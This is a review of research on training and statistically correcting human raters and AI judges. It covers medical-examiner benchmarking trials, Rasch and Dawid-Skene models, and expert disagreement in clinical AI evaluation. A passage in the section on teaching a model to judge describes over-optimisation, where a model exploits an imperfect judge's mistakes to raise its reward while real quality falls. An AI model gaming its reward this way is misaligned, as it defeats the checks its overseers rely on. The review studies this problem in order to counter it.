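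The main result was that benchmarking did not reduce the distance between examiners' scores and the average score for each video. The trial was designed to detect a 30% reduction, so it could have missed a smaller one. Benchmarking also had no detectable effect on the trial's measure of accuracy, although it made examiners slightly more confident.

The results for the two test videos are more interesting. The average scores below follow from the estimates in the trial's published statistical model.

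| | Expert panel | With benchmarking | Without benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline student: examiners who correctly gave a fail | | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| Good student: examiners who correctly gave a pass | | 88.5% | 94.1% |
| Borderline student: average score | 15 | 18.0 | 18.6 |
| Good student: average score | 20 | 20.5 | 19.6 |
| Gap between the two students | 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Benchmarking roughly doubled the odds that an examiner would fail the borderline student (odds ratio 2.13, 95% confidence interval 1.08 to 4.21), though the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to a fourfold increase. Even with benchmarking, nearly two thirds of examiners passed a student whom the panel had failed. Benchmarked examiners also failed the good student more often. That difference may be due to chance, but if it is real, the results are consistent with benchmarking simply making examiners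 stricter.

The average scores, however, suggest that benchmarking helped examiners tell the two students apart. Benchmarked examiners scored the borderline student slightly lower than the other examiners did and the good student slightly higher. The gap between their scores for the two students was half as large as the panel's, while the other examiners' gap was only a fifth as large. This is the kind of improvement that matters for preference labels, but the evidence is weak because a difference this large between the groups would occur by chance about 9% of the time, and the trial used only two test videos.

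The trial's accuracy measure could not have detected this improvement. Some of the published accuracy figures are negative, so Yeates and colleagues must have kept the sign of each error instead of counting only its size. An examiner who scores three points too high therefore cancels out one who scores three points too low. Averaged over both videos, the measure shows whether benchmarking made examiners more lenient or more severe overall, and it did neither. This trial, the largest, therefore does not support the claim that training mainly changes strictness. Its clearest effect was on a decision near the pass mark.

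Yeates and colleagues also separately analysed 60 "outlying" examiners, whose scores for the first video they watched were far from the average. On the borderline student, the benchmarked outliers' scores were typically 3.0 points from the average, compared with 4.7 for the others. This finding is less reliable than it looks. For examiners without benchmarking, the first video was one of the two test videos, so the same score could both class an examiner as an outlier and be included in the result. The benchmarked examiners had started with a benchmark video. If the researchers used that video to class them as outliers, some would have scored closer to the average on the next video by chance alone. The researchers recommend a new trial that identifies outlying examiners first and then assigns them at random.

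### Why some examiners reject the benchmark

An examiner who learns that a panel disagrees with her may not change her mind. Edwards, Yeates and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment*, interviewed 16 examiners at Keele University as they went through the benchmarking. Those whose scores were close to the panel's felt reassured. A large difference made most examiners uncomfortable, and they responded by either adopting the panel's view or finding a reason to dismiss it. One said that a large difference would make them wonder whether the researchers had sent the right video, or whether the original examiner had been unfairly harsh.

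Examiners were more willing to adjust if they thought the panel had the right expertise, its reasons clearly matched what they had seen, and they could discuss anything they didn't understand. Some were more certain of their own judgement, perhaps because the station covered their own field of practice. Examiners who knew the panel's score before watching the video tended to watch passively, so Edwards and colleagues suggest that examiners commit to their own score before seeing the panel's, and do this about a day before the examination to leave time for reflection. These recommendations are based on what examiners said about themselves, since the study was too small to measure any effect on their scores.

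A detailed rubric is not a reliable substitute for persuading people. In *Rater Expertise in a Second Language Speaking Assessment*, Davis asked 20 experienced English teachers to score recorded answers from the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. They scored 100 answers before training and 100 in each of three sessions afterwards, over about three weeks. Before training they had no rubric, only examples with scores attached, but their consistency and severity were already typical of raters for language tests in actual use.

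The training introduced the rubric, explained the scores of some examples, and gave the teachers practice in which they saw the reference score after each answer. Afterwards the teachers agreed more with one another and with the reference scores. This counts against the sceptics, but the study had no untrained group, so practice could explain some of the gain. Davis also asked the teachers to think aloud while scoring. The more and less accurate raters mentioned the criteria about equally often, but the more accurate ones went back to the examples more often and took longer to decide. One of the weaker raters tried hard to apply the rubric rigorously, but this did not improve her or his scores much. A company might therefore do better to keep scored examples in front of its raters than to lengthen their instructions.

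### Whether novices would respond differently

Most of the examiners in this research were not beginners. Everyone in the trial by Yeates and colleagues was a qualified doctor who had already trained or worked as an OSCE examiner. Both groups also received the marking scheme and a video explaining how to use it. The trial therefore measured what 35 minutes of benchmarking adds for people who already know the job. Training could add much more for people who don't. The examiners may also have had settled standards, like the practising doctors in the review by Vergis and colleagues, whereas novices' standards are less settled.

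This is a reasonable objection, but the evidence for it is thin. The online course for physical therapists helped the inaccurate raters most, but inaccurate raters are not necessarily new ones. Weitz and colleagues found no link between how much experience doctors had as examiners and how accurately they graded. Some newer examiners at Keele thought benchmarking would help them more than it would help experienced examiners, but Edwards and colleagues saw no overall difference in how the two groups experienced it.

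Two studies tested people who were new to the work. In *The role of training in student examiner rating performance*, Koo and colleagues recruited 35 third-year medical students in Singapore, who had never examined anyone, to score younger students in a mock examination. All 35 attended an hour-long calibration session on the day, and 12 chosen at random had also taken a training course a month earlier. The researchers used the scores of fifth-year students as the standard. According to Thampy and colleagues, the extra course improved accuracy at a physical examination station but not at communication stations.

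*Successful implementation of a rater training program for medical students* reports a more encouraging result. After training, medical students were able to rate technical skills, teamwork and communication in simulated emergencies involving children. The researchers concluded that a few practice videos were enough to train them.

The difference between physical examination and communication in the Singapore study may matter for AI raters, although the study was small and its standard came from other students. Thampy and colleagues point out that physical examinations have fairly explicit steps, while there are several defensible ways to talk to a patient. A chatbot's answer to a request for advice is more like the conversation. If this explanation is right, novices will learn to check answers for required facts or forbidden content more easily than they will learn what an expert considers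 a helpful reply.

More training can also make experienced examiners more accurate. Edwards and colleagues cite a 2023 trial by Kogan and colleagues in which trained assessors were accurate 58.1% of the time and untrained ones 49.7%. That gain of about eight percentage points is modest for six hours of initial training and three further modules over three months.

### Spending expert time on borderline cases

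The benchmarking trial suggests that experts could help most with borderline cases. Almost all examiners passed the good student with or without benchmarking, so the experts' explanations had little to improve. Most examiners got the borderline student wrong, and benchmarking changed the verdict of about 15 examiners in every 100. AI raters make a similar decision when they apply a cutoff, such as whether an answer is harmful enough to flag. Experts who prepare examples for raters should choose mainly answers that fall just on either side of the cutoff, and explain what puts them there.

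The same figures show why it may be unwise to calibrate everyone on everything. Benchmarking raised correct verdicts on the borderline student by 15.4 percentage points and lowered them on the good student by 5.5. If both differences are real, and benchmarking affects all clear cases as it did the good student, it would increase the total number of correct verdicts only where more than about 26% of cases are borderline. The loss on the good student may be due to chance, but a company could check for such a loss with little extra work by including some clear cases among its reference items. Yeates and colleagues suggest reserving benchmarking for examiners who are new, work infrequently or have been inconsistent, which would also save expert time.

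For preference labels, the closest equivalent of a borderline case is a pair of almost equally good answers. None of these researchers tested whether benchmarking helps with such pairs. Davis came closest when he asked raters to listen to two recordings and decide whether they deserved the same score. Raters did worse than when they scored the recordings separately, although he had expected the comparison to make small differences easier to notice. Many said it was hard to remember the first recording while judging the second. People who compare two written answers on a screen can look back at both, so they may not have this difficulty.

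Experts also have to agree on borderline cases before they can teach others to score them. The panel members' scores for the borderline test video ranged from 10 to 21 on a scale that runs from 6 to 27. Their average of 15 does not show that disagreement, and an examiner deciding whether to trust the panel would have good reason to ask about it.

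## The view that experts should correct the labels or teach a model instead

People who hold this view would have the experts correct the labels rather than retrain the raters. If a rater scores every answer a point too low, comparing her scores with the experts' on a few answers will reveal it, and a computer can add a point to all her other scores. She doesn't have to take a course, accept the experts' reasons or remember any guidance.

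Correcting the labels looks attractive next to the results of training. The long course in Kogan's trial made assessors only modestly more accurate, and some of the examiners at Keele dismissed the panel's view. Raters also forget their training, and contractors leave. A correction is a stored number, so it doesn't fade, and the company can recompute it whenever it has new reference items. The company can also correct labels it has already bought, even from people who no longer work for it, whereas training improves only the labels a rater has yet to make.

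In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) add that AI companies need such corrections more than examination boards do. Large testing organisations employ big pools of experienced raters, many of them career raters. AI companies often hire smaller groups of temporary workers, so a few unusual raters can distort the data. The two researchers still regard a well-designed scoring system as the first line of defence, though an expensive one.

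In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) already used a set of expert labels to "re-calibrate" the answers of online workers. They did this by calculation, adjusting the answers without teaching the workers anything.

### Estimating each rater's severity

The many-facet Rasch model separates the quality of an answer from the strictness of the person who scored it. It comes from educational testing, where Linacre, Marr and Myford (1996), in *Reader Calibration and Its Potential Role in Equating*, tried it on the readers who mark the Test of Written English. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish apply it to AI outputs in this form:

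log( P(k) / P(k − 1) ) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

P(k) is the probability that a rater gives an answer the score k, and P(k − 1) is the probability that she gives the next score down. Each answer has a quality, each rater has a severity, and each criterion has a difficulty, since it may be harder to score well on accuracy than on clarity. The threshold describes how hard it is to get from one score to the next. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give each rater her own thresholds, which show whether she avoids the ends of the scale.

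Suppose an answer has a quality of 1, and the difficulty and threshold are both 0. When choosing between these two scores, a rater with a severity of 0 gives the higher one 73% of the time (odds of about 2.7 to 1), while a rater with a severity of 1 gives it 50% of the time. The software works backwards from the scores to find the qualities, severities and other values that make those scores most likely.

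This only works if the raters' items overlap. If Ruth scores answers that nobody else has seen and her scores are low, she may be strict or the answers may be bad. If other raters have scored some of the same answers, the model can distinguish these explanations. It can also compare two raters who share no items, as long as a chain of other raters connects them. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest this kind of overlap and three to five ratings per output.

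Without experts, however, the model measures severity only relative to the other raters. If all of them are a point too generous, the model will not detect the error. To bring the scores to the experts' standard, a company has to fix the quality of the reference items at the experts' values and let the model estimate everyone's severity. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) did this with AI judges, using ordinary people's ratings as the standard. They fixed the hatefulness scores of 70 social media comments, each rated by more than 200 people, and measured how far nine AI judges departed from the human scale.

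Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tested their version on 6,312 ratings published by OpenAI, in which 15 trained raters scored summaries of news articles on seven-point scales. The summaries came from 19 sources, most of them AI models. On raw averages, an older model called T5 scored higher than every model that OpenAI had trained on human feedback. After the correction, two of those OpenAI models ranked highest, above even the summaries written by people.

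This striking change may not be a correction. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they were given, so a strict rater should have lowered every source's average by a similar amount without changing the order. The researchers also fitted the model to each source separately because they could not estimate a joint version. Separate fits do not necessarily share a zero point. They call the work a proof of concept, and the new ranking needs checking before anyone relies on it.

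For preference labels, the Rasch model helps only where severity doesn't cancel, such as when different people score the two answers.

### Weighing each vote by the rater's errors

The Dawid-Skene model deals with categories instead of scores, and it can change which answer wins. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for medical records, where several doctors may note different things about the same patient and nobody knows which is true. The model describes each rater by a table of error rates: for each true category, how often she gives each possible label. Once these rates are known, the probability that an item belongs to category k is proportional to

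share of items in k × P(rater 1's label, if k is true) × P(rater 2's label, if k is true) × …

and so on for every rater who labelled the item.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which this reverses a majority vote. Their categories have no names, so let them be "harmful" and "harmless", with 20% of all answers harmful. Three raters label one answer:

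| | Says "harmful" when the answer is harmful | Says "harmful" when the answer is harmless | Label for this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 75% | 40% | Harmful |
| Rater 2 | 65% | 30% | Harmful |
| Rater 3 | 90% | 20% | Harmless |

The majority label is "harmful". If the answer is harmful, the chance of this set of labels is 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10, and multiplying by the 20% share of harmful answers gives 0.00975. If it is harmless, the chance is 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, and multiplying by the 80% share of harmless answers gives 0.0768. The second figure is nearly eight times the first, so the probability that the answer is harmless is 89%.

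The first two raters often raise false alarms, so their votes count for little and together favour "harmful" by only about 4 to 1. The third rater rarely misses a harmful answer, so her vote favours "harmless" by 8 to 1. Harmless answers are also more common, which strengthens the result, but even if half of all answers were harmful, the model would still give this one a 66% probability of being harmless.

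The same method could correct a rater who likes long answers, provided the company records her choices as "longer" or "shorter" rather than "left" or "right", which carry no information about length. Suppose she picks the longer answer 95% of the time when the experts prefer it, and 60% of the time when they prefer the shorter one. Her choice of a longer answer is then only weak evidence that the experts would prefer it, favouring that answer by 1.6 to 1. Her choice of a shorter answer is stronger evidence, favouring it by 8 to 1. But someone has to suspect a length bias before the model can correct for it.

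Dawid and Skene's original method needs no experts. It starts with an estimate of the true labels, often from a majority vote, and uses it to calculate each rater's error rates. It then uses those error rates to improve the labels, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. If most raters make the same mistake, the method treats their answer as correct. For example, if nine out of ten raters favour longer answers, the tenth will seem to be the bad one. Passonneau and Carpenter note that the model can't separate correct labels from incorrect ones when too many raters are wrong in this way.

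Expert labels give the calculation some answers to treat as correct. *VGGSounder* (2025), which relabelled a collection of video clips, set the answers for a trusted subset in advance and based its initial estimate of each annotator's error rates on their mistakes on those clips. Snow and colleagues estimated the error rates from expert labels alone. Compared with a simple majority vote, this raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points when annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, and by 3.4 points when they judged which of two events happened first.

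These gains don't show that a handful of expert labels is enough. Snow and colleagues tested the method by setting aside a twentieth of the items at a time and learning from the rest, so each calculation used expert labels for 95% of the items. A worker who had done the minimum of 20 items was still judged on only about 19 of them, but a company that could afford expert labels for nearly every item would not need the workers.

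More recent work suggests that the gain depends on the kind of mistakes raters make. In simulations from *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), the Dawid-Skene model beat majority voting by six to seven percentage points, and by about nine to eleven when annotators missed items more often than they raised false alarms. Simulated annotators make their mistakes independently, as the model assumes, but real annotators may all accept the same wrong answer because it is well written.

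### Learning a rater's scale from a few scores

A company that has only a few scores from each rater may also overcorrect. If a rater's first five scores average 12 points too low, she may be strict, or she may have scored those five answers unusually low by chance. Adding the full 12 points to her later scores could make them less accurate.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, uses an old statistical remedy called shrinkage, which moves each rater's estimate towards the average for all raters. The method assumes that a rater's scores follow a straight line:

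rater's score = slope × predicted quality + offset + noise

The offset is her general generosity, and the slope is how far she spreads her scores. The predicted quality comes from a reward model that all raters share. For both the slope and the offset, PEBS then computes

final estimate = w × rater's own estimate + (1 − w) × average for all raters

w = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² measures how much raters really differ and V measures the uncertainty in this rater's estimate. V shrinks as she rates more items. With invented values of 100 for τ² and 500 for the noise in a single score, V is 500 divided by the number of scores. After five scores V is 100 and w is 0.5, so PEBS would correct the rater above by 6 points. If she still seemed 12 points too low after 20 scores, w would be 0.8 and the correction 9.6.

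Raj tested the method on PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbots' answers from 0 to 100. With one line for everybody, the typical error in predicting a person's scores was 25.5 points. Fitting a separate line to each of the 1,394 people reduced the error to 23.7, and shrinkage reduced it to 23.3, which is 8.58% lower than with the single line. Shrinkage's main advantage is that it needs less data. It beat the single line once a person had given five scores, while separate lines needed 20.

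An error of 23 points is still very large, so most of the unpredictability in people's scores evidently had little to do with how they used the scale. The method also made predictions worse for 28.1% of people, and it failed badly on another dataset with reward models built on two other language models.

PEBS cannot change which of two answers a rater is predicted to prefer, because its correction is an upward-sloping straight line, which keeps the rewards in the same order. Accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with or without the correction. Raj argues that the correction can still help, because training a language model depends on how far apart two rewards are as well as on which is higher.

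PEBS also targets each person's own scale rather than an expert's. Replacing the reward model's predictions with reference scores would let it recalibrate raters' scores to the experts' standard. Raj did not test this, but a trial could plausibly start with five reference items per rater.

### Teaching a model to judge

The other route is to teach a model what the experts know and have it judge as many outputs as the company likes. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how much expert feedback this takes. Human experts would have been too expensive, so a strong model stood in for them. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert and a small model, Qwen3-8B, learned to write short stories. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert and Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments in AI alignment.

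The expert was too "expensive" to judge every output, so a second copy of the weaker model acted as an everyday judge and supplied the rewards. Training went in rounds:

1. The writer practised and received scores from the everyday judge.
2. The expert reviewed a sample of the writer's latest work, with detailed comments and a score.
3. The researchers updated the judge using those reviews, and training continued.

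The rounds are needed because of over-optimisation. A writer trained long enough against an imperfect judge learns to produce what the judge wrongly rewards, so the judge's scores keep rising while the expert's begin to fall. Fresh reviews give the judge examples of the tricks the writer has learned since the last round.

Ye and Benton measured success as the share of a performance gap closed. The gap is between the writer before training and a writer trained directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. It was 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans.

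| How the judge learned from the expert | Task | Share of gap recovered | Expert reviews, compared with direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | Stories | 8% | |
| No feedback | Research plans | 39% | |
| Instructions in the prompt | Stories | Up to 35% | 50 times fewer (about 3,000) |
| Instructions in the prompt | Research plans | About 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, less data | Stories | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
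| Fine-tuning, more data | Stories | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning | Research plans | 100% | 10 times fewer |

Giving the judge a better rubric helped the weaker model but not the stronger one. Fine-tuning the judge worked much better for both models, but even the lightest version needed 3,000 initial reviews and another 1,500 in each round. At ten minutes per review, the first batch alone would take a human expert 500 hours.

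The experts' comments mattered more than their scores. A judge that learned from scores alone was easy to exploit, and the writer's real performance began to fall within 200 training steps in every round. A judge that learned from comments alone did as well as one that learned from both. A company that can get only one of the two from its experts should therefore ask for comments that give reasons, which the trainer also gives in the last step of a frame-of-reference course.

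The obvious weakness is that a model stood in for the expert. Its reviews and scores varied considerably, as a person's might, but Ye and Benton acknowledge that it is simpler than real experts' preferences. In the second experiment, the model it taught also belonged to the same model family. Human experts may be harder to imitate, and they disagree with one another. Ye and Benton also studied only two tasks and ran each method once or twice.

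Studies with human ratings give mixed results. *ELBench* (2026), a test of AI models for education, had three experts score a sample of answers, then compared several candidate judges with the experts' median. The best candidate reached an average weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more heavily, of 0.83. This was close to the experts' agreement with one another. The study used the expert labels to choose a judge and did not train it. Choosing the judge on the same labels that measure its accuracy slightly inflates its score.

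*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) is less encouraging. On one dataset, the best judge calibrated on human-rated examples had a correlation of 0.18 with people's average scores, compared with 0.12 for GPT-5.5, a leading model without such calibration. Neither could replace a human rater. On another, AI judges' correlation with people reached 0.42 for one criterion, close to the 0.47 between people. How well a few expert labels can tune a judge seems to depend heavily on the task.

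### Sending experts the hard cases

Experts can also skip the labels that are probably right. If three raters agree that an answer is harmless, an expert will rarely change the label. The Dawid-Skene model gives every label a probability, so the company can send experts the items closest to 50%.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) tests the same idea with models. A fast reward model scores most pairs of answers, and the pairs with uncertain scores go to a slower, stronger judge. For the same number of calls to the judge, this worked better than sending it random pairs. The paper suggests that the uncertain pairs could go to people instead.

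An expert's answer can do more good if it also settles similar cases. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a project in which two experts had spent six months writing a codebook, a set of rules for labelling what tutors say to their pupils. The researchers took the earliest version of the codebook and had six AI models use it to label 6,595 remarks. Experts then labelled a selection of the remarks on which the models disagreed most and explained their reasons, and a model rewrote the codebook accordingly.

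AI models using the rewritten codebook matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the codebook that had taken six months. The experts spent only a few more hours. When they answered general questions about the rules instead of labelling cases, the best result was 60.5%. Automatic methods that revised the instructions without expert labels made them worse than the first draft. An accuracy of 65% is still modest, but a codebook has the advantage that human raters can read it too. Nobody in this study tested whether it would help them.

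Ye and Benton, by contrast, found no benefit from choosing difficult examples. Giving the judge the expert's reviews of outputs on which its own scores varied most, or on which it disagreed most with the expert, improved it no more than random examples did. This is compatible with the result from He et al., who compared different ways of asking experts about disputed cases, so their study doesn't show how much the choice of cases contributed. An expert can also correct a doubtful label whether or not anyone learns from it, and a strange case may be a poor example to learn from.

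### What a correction cannot fix

A calculation can only use information already in the labels. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a rater who says "harmful" 90% of the time whether the answer is harmful or not. The Dawid-Skene model correctly gives her votes no weight, but that doesn't recover the money spent on them. Similarly, when a rater who can't follow a legal argument compares two answers about contract law, her label provides little or no information.

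Defenders reply that bad labels often contain more information than they seem to. A rater who is biased in a known direction can be very informative, and one who is always wrong on a yes-or-no question is as useful as one who is always right. If raters know nothing about the law, a short course wouldn't teach it to them either, so those items should go to a lawyer. This is a good answer for specialist knowledge, but it is weaker where raters could have learned the standard in an hour, since training would then have added information that correcting their labels can't.

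Corrections also assume that a rater's errors stay the same. The usual Rasch models give each rater one severity for the whole project, although she may become stricter as she tires or react to the answer she has just read. Her errors may also depend on what she is judging. *Using Multifacet Rasch Analysis to Examine the Effectiveness of Rater Training*, a study of people learning to assess airline crews, found that several of them rated particular crews inconsistently, which a single severity figure would not show. The Dawid-Skene model does not account for some items being harder than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an alternative, GLAD, which includes difficulty but assumes that raters are equally likely to err in either direction.

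The reply is that a company can keep measuring its raters by mixing seeded items into the work and recomputing each rater's correction every week. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) proposes a version of the Rasch model that allows for change over time. Raj also checked whether people's earlier scores could be used to correct their later ones. The improvement was 7.55%, only slightly less than the 8.58% from mixing early and late scores. This suggests that raters' scales were fairly stable within that dataset, but a rater may change more over months of full-time work.

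An AI judge makes its own errors, and experts may rarely see them. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), four AI judges' average scores moved by 22 to 46 points out of 100 when the researchers changed the scoring procedure. Sachdeva and Boudol found that AI judges differed from people in severity and in how they used the answer options. The nine judges agreed closely with one another about whether comments called for violence, yet on that question the steps between the five answer options were out of order. Across a set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to need stronger evidence before calling a comment hateful. A company that upgrades its judge could therefore change its standard without noticing.

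Experts can measure and correct an AI judge with the same tools they use for human raters, and fatigue doesn't affect it. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) finds that simple corrections often capture most of the useful signal from a panel of judges. Ye and Benton used about 100 expert reviews at each check to see whether their judge was still leading the writer in the right direction.

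The reply fails if the experts see only cases where the judge is unsure. When six models make the same mistake, they agree, so the item never reaches an expert. The experts therefore also have to review some items chosen at random, including ones that look easy.

Random checks can also expose mistakes by the experts. In one of Snow and colleagues' tasks, workers read sentences containing the word "president" and decided whether it meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. The majority of the ten workers disagreed with the expert label only once in 177 sentences. That sentence was about the Egyptian president, but the expert label was "head of a company", and nine of the ten workers voted against it. A correction that treated the expert label as correct would have counted those nine votes as errors.

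## The view that expert agreement is the wrong target

People who hold this view accept that raters can learn to match experts, but doubt that this always improves the labels. Nearly all the research described so far measures accuracy against reference scores, so its results are only as good as those scores. Critics argue that experts often disagree with one another, that some questions have no expert answer, and that raters may have no settled opinion for an expert to correct. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the others.

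### When experts disagree

The argument from expert disagreement runs as follows:

1. Recalibration needs a standard to move raters towards.
2. On some questions, qualified experts apply different standards.
3. They do so because they have different ideas of what good work is, so talking through their scores will not bring them together.
4. The panel's score on such a question is then a compromise that depends on who sat on the panel, and raters who learn to match it are no closer to the truth.

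Psychologists questioned reference scores long before people labelled data for chatbots. In *Meaning and Measurement of Performance Rating Accuracy*, Sulsky and Balzer (1988) objected that researchers defined "true scores" in different ways, that the experts who set them did not always agree, and that the methods for setting them did not match what the term implies. A true score should describe how well someone really performed, but in practice it is a number that a few people settled on.

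The videos in Gorman's experiment, which several later studies reused, are a good example. Three graduate students with an average of three years' experience as assessors set the reference scores, following Sulsky and Balzer's procedure. Assessors at the executives' own assessment centre had also judged one of the executives above average and another below, so the scores are probably reasonable. But the researchers had picked videos in which good and bad behaviour was easy to see. Nobody picks chatbot answers that way before sending them to raters, so experts may agree on them less.

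The most detailed evidence of such disagreement comes from mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists score 360 AI answers to invented messages about problems such as psychosis, addiction and suicidal thoughts. Four models wrote 90 answers each, and the psychiatrists did not know which model wrote which. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness, the likelihood of harm, and "boundaries" (how clear the answer was about the limits of an AI). Before scoring, they spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, scoring practice answers and discussing their differences.

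The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the answers. A value of 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.40 usually counts as poor. The results ranged from 0.09 for boundaries to 0.30 for active listening. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised these values only to between 0.22 and 0.56. They disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about answers on ADHD, although the difference between these topics was only about a seventh of a point.

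Interviews afterwards suggested that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had different priorities. One first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and was fairly generous to any answer that could not. Another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and so considered a safe but cold answer a failure. A third emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which an AI has no access to, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The first psychiatrist thought it was enough for the chatbot to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. One of the psychiatrists said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Jafari and colleagues argue that more discussion would not resolve such differences, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible position. They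 also worry that longer calibration would measure conformity instead of independent judgement.

But part of this disagreement is about strictness, which matters less for preference labels. The most lenient psychiatrist's scores averaged 4.2 and the strictest one's 3.6. On boundaries, the strictest gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was −0.20 for this factor. Jafari and colleagues take the negative value to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. But differences in strictness alone can produce a negative value. If one rater gave every answer a 4, another a 3 and another a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, even though no two of them ranked any pair of answers in opposite orders. The study therefore doesn't show how often the psychiatrists would have chosen different winners.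 It also involved only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States. None of them scored the same answer twice, so some of the apparent difference in philosophy may be ordinary inconsistency.

A much larger dataset gives less support to the idea of rival philosophies. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 doctors of whether AI answers to health questions met specific criteria. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. The doctor's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, so consistent differences in strictness between doctors account for little of it. The criterion explained another 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Allowing for doctors who were strict on some criteria and lenient on others did not reduce this remainder.

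Missing information seems to be a more ordinary cause of disagreement. Doctors disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the user's question was ambiguous or left out something important, compared with 13.4% of cases in which the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. One of the psychiatrists in the other study said that a rater has to imagine who will receive the answer, and two raters may imagine different people. Telling every rater who the user is would therefore remove some disagreement, but probably not much, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in whether doctors disagreed.

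How much experts disagree also varies with the task. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes three urologists who applied the same guidelines to 124 consultations. They showed only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful, and the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's judgement served as the reference. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians used a six-point scale to score AI tools that advise patients on how urgently they need care. Their scores matched exactly only 48.7% of the time but were within one point of each other 88.8% of the time.

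Five experts in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) agreed much more closely than the psychiatrists did. The intraclass correlations for their averaged scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, which corresponds to 0.37 to 0.76 for a single expert. Even 0.37 is above the highest figure for a single psychiatrist.

### What a detailed rubric can settle

Defenders of expert standards reply that experts often disagree because the question is too vague. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested this on suicide, one of the subjects that divided the psychiatrists. Six experienced clinicians judged 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom were at risk of suicide. They filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked at least one clear, direct question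 about safety, rather than scoring empathy or boundaries in general. After training and calibration, their alpha was 0.77, compared with 0.15 for the three psychiatrists across all factors.

The rubric also covers the question the psychiatrists disagreed on most. A chatbot that never reminds the user it is an AI gets "suboptimal but low potential for harm". Clinicians can agree on whether a reminder appeared even if their philosophies differ. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) likewise reports that narrow items tied to specific behaviour gave more reproducible results than several broad ratings, such as how well a patient's concerns were addressed.

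This is a strong reply, but it has limits. All six clinicians worked for the same company and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that sharing an employer may have inflated the clinicians' agreement. Even so, the three clinicians who judged each conversation were unanimous on only 75% of the verdicts. When two clinicians differed, the most common split was between the best rating and the worst. Disagreement over a single item could cause this, because one serious fault was enough for the worst rating.

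The clinicians' agreement also doesn't show that a missing reminder really is a minor fault, because the people who wrote the rubric decided that. A rubric at least lets its writers debate the question once, instead of leaving each rater to settle it privately on every answer.

For some criteria, it may be better not to resolve disagreement among experts. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* contrasts two questions about a medical note: whether it kept an emergency instruction, and whether it is complete enough. If clinicians disagree about the first, one of them has made a mistake and they should work out who. But they can have good reasons to differ on completeness, and that disagreement is worth recording. A company can therefore recalibrate raters on the emergency instruction with some confidence, but if it also recalibrates them on completeness, it should say whose standard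 it is using.

### When the question is what people want

Another argument applies even if all the experts agree. Some labels are supposed to record what the rater wants, or what people like her want. An expert may know more about medicine or law, but has no special knowledge of other people's wishes and no obvious right to overrule them. If the company trains the rater to answer as the expert would, her labels will repeat the expert's wishes instead of recording her own.

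Whether this argument applies depends on the rater's role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Under "extension", raters apply the designers' judgement to new cases. Under "evidence", they help the designers learn either a fact or what a community thinks. Under "authority", they help decide how the system should behave because they represent the people it affects.

| Role | Example | Whose standard counts | Does expert recalibration make sense? |
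|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | The company's | Yes, with the designers as the experts |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this dose of a medicine correct? | The medical facts | Yes, with doctors or pharmacists as the experts |
| Evidence about a community | Would people find these song lyrics offensive? | The community's | No |
| Authority | Should the chatbot take a side on assisted dying? | The public's | No |

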